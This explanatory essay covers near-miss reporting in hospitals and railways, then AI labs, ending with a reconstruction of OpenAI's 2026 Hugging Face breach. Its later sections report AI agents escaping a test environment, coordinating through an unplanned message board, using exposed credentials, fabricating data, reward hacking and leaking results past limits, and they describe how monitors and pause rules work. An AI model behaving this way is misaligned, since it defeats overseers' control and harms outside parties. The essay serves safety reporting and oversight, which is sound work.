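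7. Check her shifts, appraisal and pay over the following months. If any of them has become worse, find out who made the decision and why, because retaliation may look like an ordinary change of assignment.

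## Does a rise in reports mean that an organization is safer?

Managers who respond well to reports will probably receive more of them, and somebody will then ask whether the organization is getting safer or more dangerous. The count can't answer that, because it depends on three things at once:

reports = events × share that staff notice × share of noticed events that staff report

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 near-misses in a year. Staff notice half of them and report a tenth of those, so the safety office receives 50 reports. The table gives three possible versions of the next year.

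| | Near-misses | Noticed | Reported, of those noticed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 50% | 10% | 50 |
| Next year: safer and more open | 500 | 80% | 25% | 100 |
| Next year: more dangerous, no more open | 2,000 | 50% | 10% | 100 |
| Next year: more dangerous and more afraid | 2,000 | 50% | 2.5% | 25 |

Reports double if the hospital halves its near-misses and staff report a much larger share of them, but they also double if near-misses double and staff report the same share. A board that wanted fewer reports would prefer the last row, where near-misses have doubled and staff have mostly stopped reporting them.

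In the safer version, the share of near-misses that reach the safety office rises from 5% to 20%. Reviews of patients' records suggest that shares this low are realistic, so reports can rise a lot without any change in events. The count is more informative where staff already report nearly everything. If they report 90% of some kind of event, greater openness can add at most 11% to the count, so a larger rise must mean more events. Staff had reported every patient fall in HHS OIG's 2008 sample, so hospitals like those sampled should take a jump in reported falls seriously.

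### Reporting rates and patients' outcomes

England's health service, the NHS, has collected incident reports in a national database, the National Reporting and Learning System, since 2003. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) studied 5.9 million of these reports from 148 acute hospital trusts, the organizations that run general hospitals. The trusts sent 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million in the last year of the study. English hospitals did not become that much more dangerous in a decade. Trusts were still joining the scheme in the early years, and contributing became compulsory in 2010, according to *Harms from discharge to primary care*.

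Howell and colleagues then compared each trust's reporting rate in 2011 with its mortality, patient opinions, legal claims against it and staff answers to a national survey. The median trust had 5.87 reports per 100 admissions.

| Compared with the reporting rate | Rank correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, relative to the number expected | −.01 | No |
| Patients' rating of their care | .09 | No |
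| Legal claims per bed | −.15 | No |
| Staff had seen an incident in the last month | .09 | No |
| Staff had reported an incident in the last month | .18 | Yes |
| The trust encourages reporting | .26 | Yes |
| The trust tells staff about incidents | .23 | Yes |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | .20 | Yes |
| The trust keeps reports confidential | .17 | Yes |
| The trust punishes people involved in incidents | −.18 | Yes |

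Trusts whose staff saw more incidents did not have significantly higher reporting rates, but trusts that encouraged reporting did, as we would expect if the rate mostly reflects how willing staff are to report. This also fits Edmondson's finding that units with better-rated managers had more recorded errors. But the correlations are weak. The strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the trusts' rankings, and with so many comparisons, one or two could be due to chance. The results give modest support to Reason's conditions of confidentiality and feedback.

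Howell and colleagues wrote in their abstract that trusts with more reports had significantly fewer legal claims, but in their results the link is not statistically significant. They also found that trusts with more claims had more reports of harm, perhaps because staff are keener to document an injury that might lead to a claim.

Reporting may still improve safety even though it isn't linked with mortality, because most hospital deaths are not the result of errors and mortality is a poor guide to avoidable deaths. But without such a link, a regulator can't rank hospitals by how much they report, and Howell and colleagues advised against trying. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) had also found no link between high reporting and poor outcomes in an earlier study of the NRLS, and attributed this to the small number of reports at the time. Howell and colleagues had far more reports and still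 found no link.

### A rail scheme tested against derailments

A better test of a reporting scheme would use accidents that a company records whether or not anyone sends in a confidential report. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) paid for such a test when it set up the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS).

American railroads were a hard place to try it. Under a 1908 law, injured rail workers can win compensation only if they show that the railroad was negligent, so each side has a financial reason to blame the other. Managers also relied heavily on discipline.

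C3RS borrowed from the aviation schemes:

1. An employee sends a report to an outside body, which is now NASA.
2. Its staff interview the reporter if necessary, combine reports of the same event and remove identifying details.
3. A peer review team of union members, managers and FRA inspectors looks for causes and recommends changes.
4. Senior managers decide whether to make them.

Each railroad agreed with its unions and the FRA on which events would earn protection from discipline. The FRA waived rules that would otherwise have required the railroad to withdraw an engineer's certificate. One important case was the "run-through switch", in which a train passes through a switch set the wrong way and damages it. To be protected in that case, an employee had to file a report and also tell managers promptly so that they could repair the switch.

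In *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) followed four railroads for five years each. Two were freight sites, run by Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, and two were passenger railroads, Amtrak and New Jersey Transit. The evaluators used interviews, surveys and the companies' own accident records, and numbered the sites to hide their identities. They could not assign railroads to the reporting scheme at random, but for two of the sites they obtained figures from comparable areas outside it.

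| Site | What the evaluators counted | Before, or low use | After, or high use | Change | Change in the comparison area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments caused by human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9% (not significant) |
| 2 | Derailments caused by run-through switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No comparison |
| 3 | Derailments in rail yards, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% (not significant) | No comparison |
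| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | −40% |

Site 1 provides the best evidence that C3RS prevented accidents. The comparison area belonged to the same railroad, answered to the same senior manager and had similar traffic, yet it did not improve. But its derailment rate was already less than half of Site 1's at the start, so Site 1 had more room to improve. Site 1 also ran another safety programme for some of the period, which may explain part of its improvement.

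Derailments at Site 4 fell by almost a third, but they fell even faster in the parts of the railroad without C3RS. The fall would have looked like a success without that comparison. The falls at Sites 2 and 3 were no larger than Site 4's, and neither site had a comparison area.

At Site 2 the improvement was significant only when the evaluators compared high-use months with low-use months. They counted a month as high use if staff reported at least one run-through switch, and as low use if it fell before C3RS began or had no such reports. An effect is easier to find this way than in a plain before-and-after comparison. The evaluators did adjust for snow, which was unusually heavy during the C3RS years and can cause derailments.

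The fall at Site 2 also has a believable explanation. Crews who had damaged a switch used to try to repair it themselves to avoid discipline, and a bad repair could derail the next train. Once they were protected from discipline, they told a manager, who sent someone qualified. The protection could therefore prevent a derailment before the peer review team had analysed anything.

### The site with the most reports

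Site 4 received more than three times as many reports per eligible employee as any other site, but C3RS had no measurable effect on its derailments. According to the evaluators, some staff there treated the scheme as a "get out of jail free" card and left out details that the peer review team needed. The railroad had introduced a harsher discipline system, and it disciplined one reporter for an offence connected with his report, who lost six months' work as a result. Union members did not help carry out changes, and few were made.

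At Site 1, by contrast, a rise in recorded events coincided with fewer accidents. About two years into the scheme, the company's records of run-through switches and similar incidents rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month. The cost of incidents caused by human factors, adjusted for traffic and inflation, then fell by 53%, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the evaluators had left out one month with a derailment that cost more than $2 million. Site 2 also recorded more run-through switches as staff stopped hiding them, which gave some people a poor opinion of C3RS. The program's supporters had to explain that the switches had been getting damaged all along.

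A scheme that protects people from discipline can also distort other measures of safety. Site 3's discipline hearings fell by 39%, from 3.3 a month to 2.0. The evaluators estimated that the railroad had avoided 89 hearings at about $10,000 each, saving $890,000. But hearings would fall under such a scheme even if staff broke just as many rules. For the same reason, the evaluators could not use the number of engineers who lost their certificates to judge whether speeding had declined, although speeding was the most common subject of reports.

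Effects on injuries were limited. Injuries fell by 18% at Site 2 while it was carrying out relevant changes, but did not improve at Sites 3 and 4. At all four sites, even Site 4, staff thought better of their supervisors by the end. Both freight sites later left C3RS, including Site 1, where results were strongest but people worried about confidentiality in a national database.

More recent evaluations have not settled the question. In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) found that railroads in C3RS sometimes had lower accident rates than others, but not consistently. The comparison could not account for other differences between the railroads. They still took the growth in reports as a sign of success, though they noted that 13 more railroads had joined during the latest rise. One of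 the largest US railroads has since tried C3RS, but the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) was meant to improve how the pilot was run, not to measure its effect on accidents.

### Collecting too much and changing too little

Critics in England had complained for years that hospitals gathered reports but learned little from them. The NRLS soon held far more reports than ASRS, which had started 27 years earlier, but *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* found little evidence from long-term studies that care had become safer. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) quotes a critique of incident reporting as an "industry" in which health services put their effort into processing data.

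Their review of 19 studies includes a survey of 267 staff at five English hospitals. Only 28% of those who had filed a report said they received feedback, 33% thought the main problem had been solved, and 60% had noticed similar incidents happening again. These are opinions from a small number of hospitals, and some of the repeated incidents may have been hard to prevent.

The NHS first tried to focus on the worst cases. Its Serious Incident Framework, updated in 2015, set thresholds for a full investigation and recommended root cause analysis, which works back from an event to its underlying causes. Criticism continued, and in August 2022 the NHS published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which lets organizations match their response more flexibly to the incident. The NHS has also replaced the NRLS with a new reporting service, Learn from Patient Safety Events.

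One endoscopy department already worked in a similar way. Of 73 incidents, it gave six a full root cause analysis, 12 a shorter one and two a structured review of the patient's care, and the head of endoscopy examined the other 53. The staff who ran this system said it made it easier to act on incidents and learn from them. Such a system can give most reports a quick answer and leave investigators time for the few that need weeks of work. It depends on somebody choosing those few by what could have happened, not by the actual outcome.

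The review by Louch and colleagues covers the years before the 2022 framework, so it can't show whether the framework works better. A good test would be whether staff now see fewer incidents recur, which a count of reports would not show.

### What to track instead

Three other measures are more useful than the number of reports, though each can mislead.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
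|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | Median days from a report to a real answer, with unanswered reports listed separately | Stock replies are quick |
| Share of reports that led to a change | Reports that led to a completed change ÷ reports closed | A poster counts as much as a redesigned machine |
| Share of known events that staff reported | Independently found events that staff also reported ÷ all independently found events | Independent checks miss most near-misses |

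C3RS reply times partly reflect the 30 to 90 days that reports take to reach the railroad. Part of that delay is because NASA has held each report for at least 30 days to protect the reporter's identity.

For the second measure, an organization should record what kind of change it made. Multer and colleagues classified 232 changes that railroads made after C3RS reports. Administrative changes, such as new procedures or training, made up 43.5%, and signs, notices and similar prompts made up 27.2%. Engineering changes, the kind most likely to work even when somebody makes a mistake, made up 15.5%. Only one railroad in the evaluation formally tracked its changes against its safety data. Ranney and colleagues recommended choosing a measure that matches the change, such as counting derailments caused by run-through switches after a campaign about switches.

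With the third measure, an organization can also estimate the total number of events from the number of reports. If an independent check finds that staff reported 20% of known events, 100 reports imply about 500 events. But if the check found only 50 events, ten of which staff had reported, the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, and the number of events from about 300 to 900. A hospital would need a much larger check to be confident that its near-misses had halved. The estimate also assumes that staff are as likely to report the events the checkers miss as the ones they find.

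A count can still show where to ask questions. If one ward has sent no reports for six months while similar wards send ten a month, the safety office should find out why.

### Why a target spoils the count

Suppose a ward sends 20 reports a month, four of them about errors that could have killed someone, and the hospital sets a target of 40. The easiest way to reach it is to add 20 reports about late meals and missing pens. The count doubles, but the hospital still learns of only four dangerous errors, and its analysts have half as much time for each report. Staff can also split one event into two reports, or ask three people to report the same event.

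In a survey of 581 clinicians at 11 English NHS trusts, which Louch and colleagues include in their review, some said that staff completed reports to meet targets rather than to improve care. The survey does not show how often this happened, but staff who believe it happens have less reason to write a careful report.

A target for fewer reports is worse, because staff can meet it by saying nothing, as they can with a bonus for a clean injury record. Even without a formal target, a regulator that compares reporting rates can have a similar effect. Hospitals have a reason to discourage reports if the regulator treats a high rate as a sign of danger, and a reason to inflate the number if it treats a high rate as a sign of openness. Either way, the rate becomes less useful once hospitals know how the regulator will interpret it.

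The better measures can go wrong in the same way if managers' pay depends on them. A safety office under pressure to reply within a week may stop investigating difficult reports properly. The share of known events that staff reported is the hardest measure for them to manipulate, provided the people looking for those events don't answer to the managers being judged. Even then, staff may learn which events the checkers look for and report only those.

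## What should count as a reportable near-miss in an AI lab?

Staff can't report near-misses reliably until they know what counts as one. Reason drew that lesson from the Swedish study of incident reporting. Operators at the Dutch chemical plant left out some of their own recovered errors because they thought the reporting system wasn't meant for such errors.

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have no agreed definition of a near-miss to borrow. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025 even on what an AI "incident" was. They use the word for events that caused harm or could have. They call hazards that have not yet led to an event, such as a flaw in a model, "issues". The dead gas detector at Manuele's plant would be an issue by this definition. A researcher filling in a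 form shouldn't have to distinguish incidents from issues, and some nuclear and aviation schemes seem to accept reports of both.

### A definition for a working day

A lab could give its researchers this rule, which is built from the experience of older industries and which nobody has tested:

An event or condition should count as a reportable near-miss if it surprised the person who noticed it or departed from an instruction, plan or safeguard, and if that person can complete the sentence "If ___ had been different, ___ could have happened."

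The second blank is for the harm. It could be injury or loss to somebody, unauthorized access to a system or data, people losing the ability to stop a model, or a safety decision based on wrong information. The last of these needs to be on the list because an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, rarely hurts anybody by itself. If an evaluation misses a dangerous ability, any injury will come months later, after the lab has released the model and somebody has misused it. A researcher can't foresee all of that at the time, but can see that the lab is about to rely on a bad test.

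The first blank is for whatever prevented the harm, which may be a safeguard, an alert colleague or luck. "Luck" is an especially useful answer because it means nothing would stop the same thing from happening again.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a good example. OpenAI had trained a model to work alone for long periods. When the model's commands kept hanging, it issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on that part of the system. The command timed out. A researcher could report, "If the command had not timed out, a lot of running work could have been lost." OpenAI rated the event as low in severity, which may be right if only the model's own work was at risk. But the timeout was luck, so it doesn't justify a low rating.

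The July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, was an adverse event. Researchers could use the same form to report adverse events and near-misses. If an event is still going on, the researcher should first call someone who can stop it, then fill in the form.

### Four classes

The rule covers four classes of near-miss. All the examples in the table are invented.

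| Class | What happened | Harm avoided | What avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | A model claims to have run a safety check that it skipped | The team relies on a check that never took place | A researcher reads the log |
| Model behaviour | A model finds the answers to a safety test and copies them | The lab thinks the model is safer than it is | A researcher doubts the perfect score |
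| Model behaviour | A model asked to tidy one folder deletes a colleague's files | The colleague loses a month's work | Last night's backup |
| Evaluation | A team stops a test of weapons knowledge halfway to meet a launch date | The lab releases a model with a dangerous ability it doesn't know about | The launch slips for another reason, and the team finishes the test |
| Evaluation | A team tests an older version than the one due for release | The safety case describes the wrong model | An engineer compares version numbers the day before |
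| Evaluation | A team uses a test that it knows misses some failures | A faulty model passes | A different test finds the fault |
| Safeguards | Someone switches off a filter for a test and forgets to restore it | Users get help with an attack | Nobody asks for such help that weekend |
| Safeguards | A misconfigured test environment has internet access | A model interferes with outside systems | The task gives the model no reason to go online |
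| Safeguards | Someone dismisses an alert without opening it | A real intrusion continues | The next shift looks again |
| Decisions | A manager decides that a score just over a safety threshold doesn't count | The model goes out without the protections the threshold requires | A review board insists on them |
| Decisions | A manager overrules a tester who wants another week | The lab launches with a serious fault | Another team happens to find it |

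Model behaviour is the easiest class of near-miss to recognize. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. In one case described in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, someone asked a model for earnings figures. The model found access keys exposed online and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made some up and presented them as genuine, and a user would have had to check the source to find out.

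The outcome can be a poor guide to how serious such a case is. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of one test only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model got around the limits on outside access and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, because the benchmark's instructions said to submit them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already used the method in their own entries. The leak did little damage because it revealed a technique for training a small model faster. If the information had been confidential or dangerous, closing the submission would not have undone the leak.

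Evaluation near-misses are visible only if somebody wrote down a plan. If a team meant to run 200 tasks but ran 120, for example, others can't spot the shortfall unless the team recorded its plan. Researchers should therefore record a test's version, number of tasks and known weaknesses before they start.

Labs can have good reasons to turn safeguards off. OpenAI turns off certain protections in some cybersecurity tests because the results would otherwise understate what a model can do. Staff should report a safeguard that is off if nobody approved turning it off, if it stays off after the test, or if nothing else separates the model from the outside world.

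Decisions are the hardest class, because people can often disagree honestly about whether a threshold has been met. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes deciding whether a model has reached a risk threshold as a "holistic judgment". After the July breach, one expert said that on a plain reading the models had met OpenAI's "critical" standard for cyber capability, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). But the standard's wording was vague enough to dispute, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models had met it.

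Staff can't report every judgement they dislike, so this class needs a narrower trigger. They could report when somebody changes the meaning of a threshold after seeing the result, or overrules a safety concern without writing down why. OpenAI says when it accepts a risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. If staff could see that document, they could also report when one of those conditions occurred.

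It may also be impossible to say what prevented the harm. The overruled tester may have been wrong, and there may have been no fault to find. The form should accept "not known yet", and the safety office should look again after the next round of tests. A report about a decision should describe the evidence and the decision without guessing at people's motives. Someone who suspects deliberate concealment needs a whistleblowing channel.

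### Why the aviation definition fits badly

Danish air traffic controllers know when they must report a loss of separation, because the rules set a minimum distance between aircraft and everybody knows the danger is a collision. Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider, also received few enough of these reports to look into each one. Staff at an AI lab have much less guidance on what to report.

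Odd model behaviour is common. In its technical report on the July breach, OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, is a common problem in training and evaluations. OpenAI also found 27 instances of an unreleased model editing the summaries it used to continue its own work, ITPro reported. Reporting each instance separately would waste everyone's time, so a lab should ask for one report per behaviour, with a count of the instances.

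The harm is also often hypothetical. A model that cheats on a maths test in an isolated environment hurts nobody. It could cause harm only if it did something similar in real work, with access to something valuable, and nobody can say how likely that is. Some tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour. If researchers test whether a model will lie, and it lies, the test has worked. The near-miss would be failing to tell the result to the people deciding whether to release the model.

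Labs don't have an agreed standard of normal either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and notes that most AI risk-management standards date from before general-purpose models. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry had no explicit standards for disclosing misalignment (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). Normal behaviour also changes from one model to the next. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, while the long-running model often kept looking for a way round them.

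The rule above avoids some of this problem by comparing events with the lab's own instructions and plans, but a lab with few written plans will have few departures to report. Asking staff to report what surprises them helps, but they become less surprised by events they see often. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that some of the most important failures look so much like ordinary operation that organizations come to treat them as normal. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data, but the experienced nurses who saw little point in reporting near-misses may also have come to see them as normal.

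Companies can also leave out events because they resemble earlier ones. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026 but did not disclose it. It later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. That decision was about public disclosure, not internal reporting, but the Dutch operators also gave "we knew about that already" as one of their reasons for leaving errors out. A repeat is worth recording because it suggests that the last fix failed or that nobody made one.

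### How many reports can reviewers read?

Wei and Heim describe several ways to define what people should report. A scheme can invite any possible issue, list the types it wants, or set triggers based on outcomes, system behaviour or broken procedures. They leave open which is best for AI, but warn that a scheme with too low a threshold will attract too many reports of doubtful value.

For example, a hypothetical lab might run AI agents, which are models that can use software tools on their own, 100,000 times a week. In 200 of those runs, the model does something that meets the definition of a near-miss. A monitoring program flags suspicious runs, and five reviewers each spend 30 hours a week reading them. Each flagged run takes ten minutes to read, so together they can read 900 a week.

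| Setting of the monitor | Near-misses flagged | False alarms | Hours needed to read every flag | Near-misses found in 150 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: flags 90% of near-misses and 2% of harmless runs | 180 | 1,996 | 363 | 74 |
| Middle: flags 70% and 0.5% | 140 | 499 | 107 | 140 |
| Strict: flags 40% and 0.05% | 80 | 50 | 22 | 80 |

Reviewers find the fewest near-misses with the sensitive setting, even though it flags the most. They have time to check only about 41% of its 2,176 flags, so if they pick at random, they will find about 41% of the near-misses it flagged. With the middle setting, they find almost twice as many and have about 43 hours left, enough to spend an hour on each of 43 staff reports.

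A real lab wouldn't know there were 200 near-misses to find, which would make it hard to choose a setting. Reading unflagged runs at random would be a very slow way to find what the monitor had missed. The middle setting would leave 60 near-misses among 99,361 unflagged runs, so reviewers would need about 276 hours to find each one.

OpenAI used a less demanding check before it restored access to its long-running model. It reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. However, the model may not misbehave in the same way on a second attempt, and a lab can only use this check to test for kinds of misbehaviour it already knows about.

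Reviewers can also find more of the serious cases by reading flags in order of how bad the outcome could have been. A lab could adapt the test that Bayona and colleagues used in construction, which looked at the energy involved and whether a direct control was in place. The lab could ask what the model was able to reach, such as outside systems, other people's data or its own safeguards, and whether anything would have stopped the model if it had tried to cause harm. It is unknown whether near-misses chosen this way would resemble AI accidents, and there have been few accidents to compare them with.

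The threshold should be lower for staff than for the monitor. People in hospitals and factories report far too little, and anyone who takes the trouble to write a report has already decided that the event matters. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff to come forward even if they are unsure that what they saw was misconduct, and it names AI safety concerns as a category. This is good advice for near-misses too, though a misconduct policy is an awkward place to handle honest mistakes.

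If even staff reports become too numerous, the lab can borrow from Seferian's hospital scheme. It would ask staff to report every potentially serious event, but minor ones only when they concern a problem the lab is investigating.

### What should leave the lab

The lab must also decide which near-misses to report to others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, addressed this in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). The Forum defines "incident reporting" as formally notifying a government body about an event that meets defined criteria. It recommends that near-misses, anomalies and other "precursor events" that don't meet those criteria should normally be shared voluntarily.

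The Forum worries that broad mandatory triggers would produce so many reports that they hid the serious ones. Vague triggers would also lead companies to report different things. And companies would share fewer early warnings if sharing one could oblige them to report it to a regulator. Aviation provides some support for keeping voluntary and mandatory reporting separate, since ASRS takes voluntary reports while accidents go to the authorities.

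But the Forum's members are the companies that a mandatory rule would bind, so they have an interest in keeping mandates narrow. Their own voluntary agreement, signed in March 2025, is narrow too. It covers exploitable weaknesses, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It doesn't cover an overruled concern or an evaluation cut short to meet a launch date. Such near-misses could be too minor for the regulator and also fall outside the agreement.

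*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made a wider proposal. It suggested that developers tell governments, other developers and independent experts about harms that did not materialize, and about internal procedures that had not worked or that the developer had not adopted. This would cover all four classes. But a tester who expects a report to reach a government may leave out the most useful part, such as a manager's request to hurry. Removing names would help less than it does in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was involved.

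Wei and Heim take a position between these two. They found that in other industries, mandatory reporting generally applies to severe harm, while near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary. Like the Forum, they want clear definitions. But they suggest letting employees, users and outside experts report near-misses, whereas the Forum has so far piloted sharing only among its member companies.

Companies can exploit a narrow definition of what must be reported. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI rule that covered only "security incidents" could similarly leave out cases where a model exceeds its permissions without breaking into anything.

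### When to wake somebody up

Some events are too urgent to report by form. OpenAI said in its technical report that it was developing severity-based triggers to define which behaviours staff must escalate and how to respond at each level. Its examples were attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls.

OpenAI's monitors already alert security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations if nobody responds.

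The pause rule is the most important part because it makes doubt enough reason to stop a run. Without it, a responder who isn't sure may let the run continue, since stopping it wastes expensive work and the alert will probably turn out to be false. But if false alarms stop too many runs, researchers will press for less sensitive triggers. OpenAI has already tuned the monitoring of its long-running model to interrupt people less, though it says this didn't weaken the safeguards.

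A list of reasons to page someone is too short to define a near-miss. All three of OpenAI's examples concern model behaviour, and a cancelled test may be worth reporting without being urgent enough to page anyone. OpenAI's governance framework defines severe harm in terms of risks such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and staff who used that threshold would report almost nothing. The company's internal incident response plan has a broader scope and accepts reports of potential incidents from employees, users and automated monitoring.

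### What monitors catch and what only staff can report

Automated monitors can review far more than people can, and OpenAI is extending its monitors to training runs, evaluations and the coding agents its staff use. They check a model's written reasoning, tool use and sequence of actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around security. The sequence matters because steps that look acceptable individually may be harmful together.

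Monitors also cover only the work that somebody has connected them to, and OpenAI's earlier efforts concentrated on internal coding more than on research. A more capable model may also learn to avoid detection. OpenAI's governance framework treats a model's ability to evade monitoring of its reasoning as a sign that it has reached a higher risk tier.

Even a perfect monitor of models would miss most evaluation and decision near-misses, because people cause them. Simple software can help with some. It can notice that a team ran 120 of 200 planned tasks, or that the version tested isn't the version due for release. It can't tell that a manager asked the team to stop. Only staff can report things like:

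- pressure to finish a test early or to soften its conclusions
- a flaw in a test that the whole team knows about but nobody has written down
- a reviewer who signs something off without the time to read it or the authority to refuse
- a concern that somebody raised in a meeting and the minutes left out
- an alert that somebody closed unread because the last ten had been false

The alert shows how the two sources complement each other. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a long session, the user can review what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. A log can record that the user pressed "continue" after four seconds, while the user knows whether they did so because the alarm was obviously false or because a deadline was an hour away.

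A lab could fill this gap the way British Airways did with its flight recorder data. Whenever a monitor flags a serious run, somebody outside the management line could talk to the researcher in confidence.

The lab could also check how many of the flagged events staff had already reported on their own. This would give it an estimate of underreporting that most hospitals would struggle to get, but only for model behaviour. Staff may also stop reporting odd behaviour if they assume the monitor has seen it, so the lab should tell them which work the monitor doesn't cover. A rushed evaluation usually leaves no second record, so if the people who ran it say nothing, the lab may never find out.

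## What did OpenAI's staff see and report before the July 2026 breach?

The record of what OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face breach, and what they did about it, is unusually full. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment it had designed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorized channels, got onto the internet and reached other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

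Staff had seen signs of this behaviour more than six weeks earlier. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### What staff noticed, and when

The models, working as agents, got their software from a shared server. On 12 May, one of them left a note there asking other agents for a file it couldn't find. Others began leaving notes too, and the server became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned. The table shows what staff noticed after that, according to OpenAI's technical report.

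| Date | What came to light | Who knew | Whom they told | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Unknown | Unknown |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Responders, who traced it to a cybersecurity test and the message board | Unknown | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
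| 5 July | The server had failed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Responders and the leaders of incident response | The server's developer, on 6 July | To take the server offline, rebuild it and close the routes the agents had used |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Unknown | Unknown | To restart the cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders | Hugging Face, on 20 July, and the public, on 21 July | To stop the test and disable it everywhere |

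OpenAI describes the May observation in a single sentence, so we don't know which team made it, whether anyone filed a report or what the team thought was happening. It was at least a near-miss, since agents had got online when they weren't supposed to. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run also used other people's exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July breach, and it doesn't say when it learned of the incident.

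The responders on 27 June understood much more. They worked out that agents were using the server both as a message board and to move through the network. On-call staff still advised that the test could continue, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

The on-call staff's judgment is partly understandable. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, but responders don't seem to have discovered this until 5 July, so the staff were judging a milder problem than the one they had. Models also misbehave often in tests, so an alert that looks like an obvious warning after the breach may have seemed ordinary at the time. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts came to nothing.

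Even so, a pause could have been justified even if staff thought an escape was unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping the test would have wasted $100,000 of computing and staff time, and an escape would have cost $10 million. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above 1%. People can easily ask for proof that the test must stop instead, which is a much harder standard to meet. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Under pressure from the launch schedule, engineers who wanted a delay had come to need proof that a launch was unsafe. OpenAI's newer rule for severe alerts reverses that standard by making doubt enough reason to pause.

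### The restart on 7 July

By 5 July, OpenAI was treating the problem as a security incident. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed, or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. The staff who responded to the June alert had known about the board for eight days, and the team in May had known for nearly six weeks. Like United's warning about the approach to Dulles, the information had not reached the people who needed it, even though this time they all worked for the same company.

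If the leaders had known about the message board, they would have had reason to fix more than the server. Closing its security holes and starting again was reasonable if the holes were the whole problem, but it would only give a new obstacle to agents that had learned to help one another get round their restrictions. On 8 July, a day after the tests restarted, agents found another way to leave notes on the server and got back onto the internet. Some of them were versions of a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use.

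According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, Senator Josh Hawley called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour. That is fair if whoever approved the restart knew what the June responders knew. If they did not, the more serious fault was that nobody had told them. OpenAI responded to senators' questions by saying that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). In that report, OpenAI also promised to clarify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was not clear enough in July.

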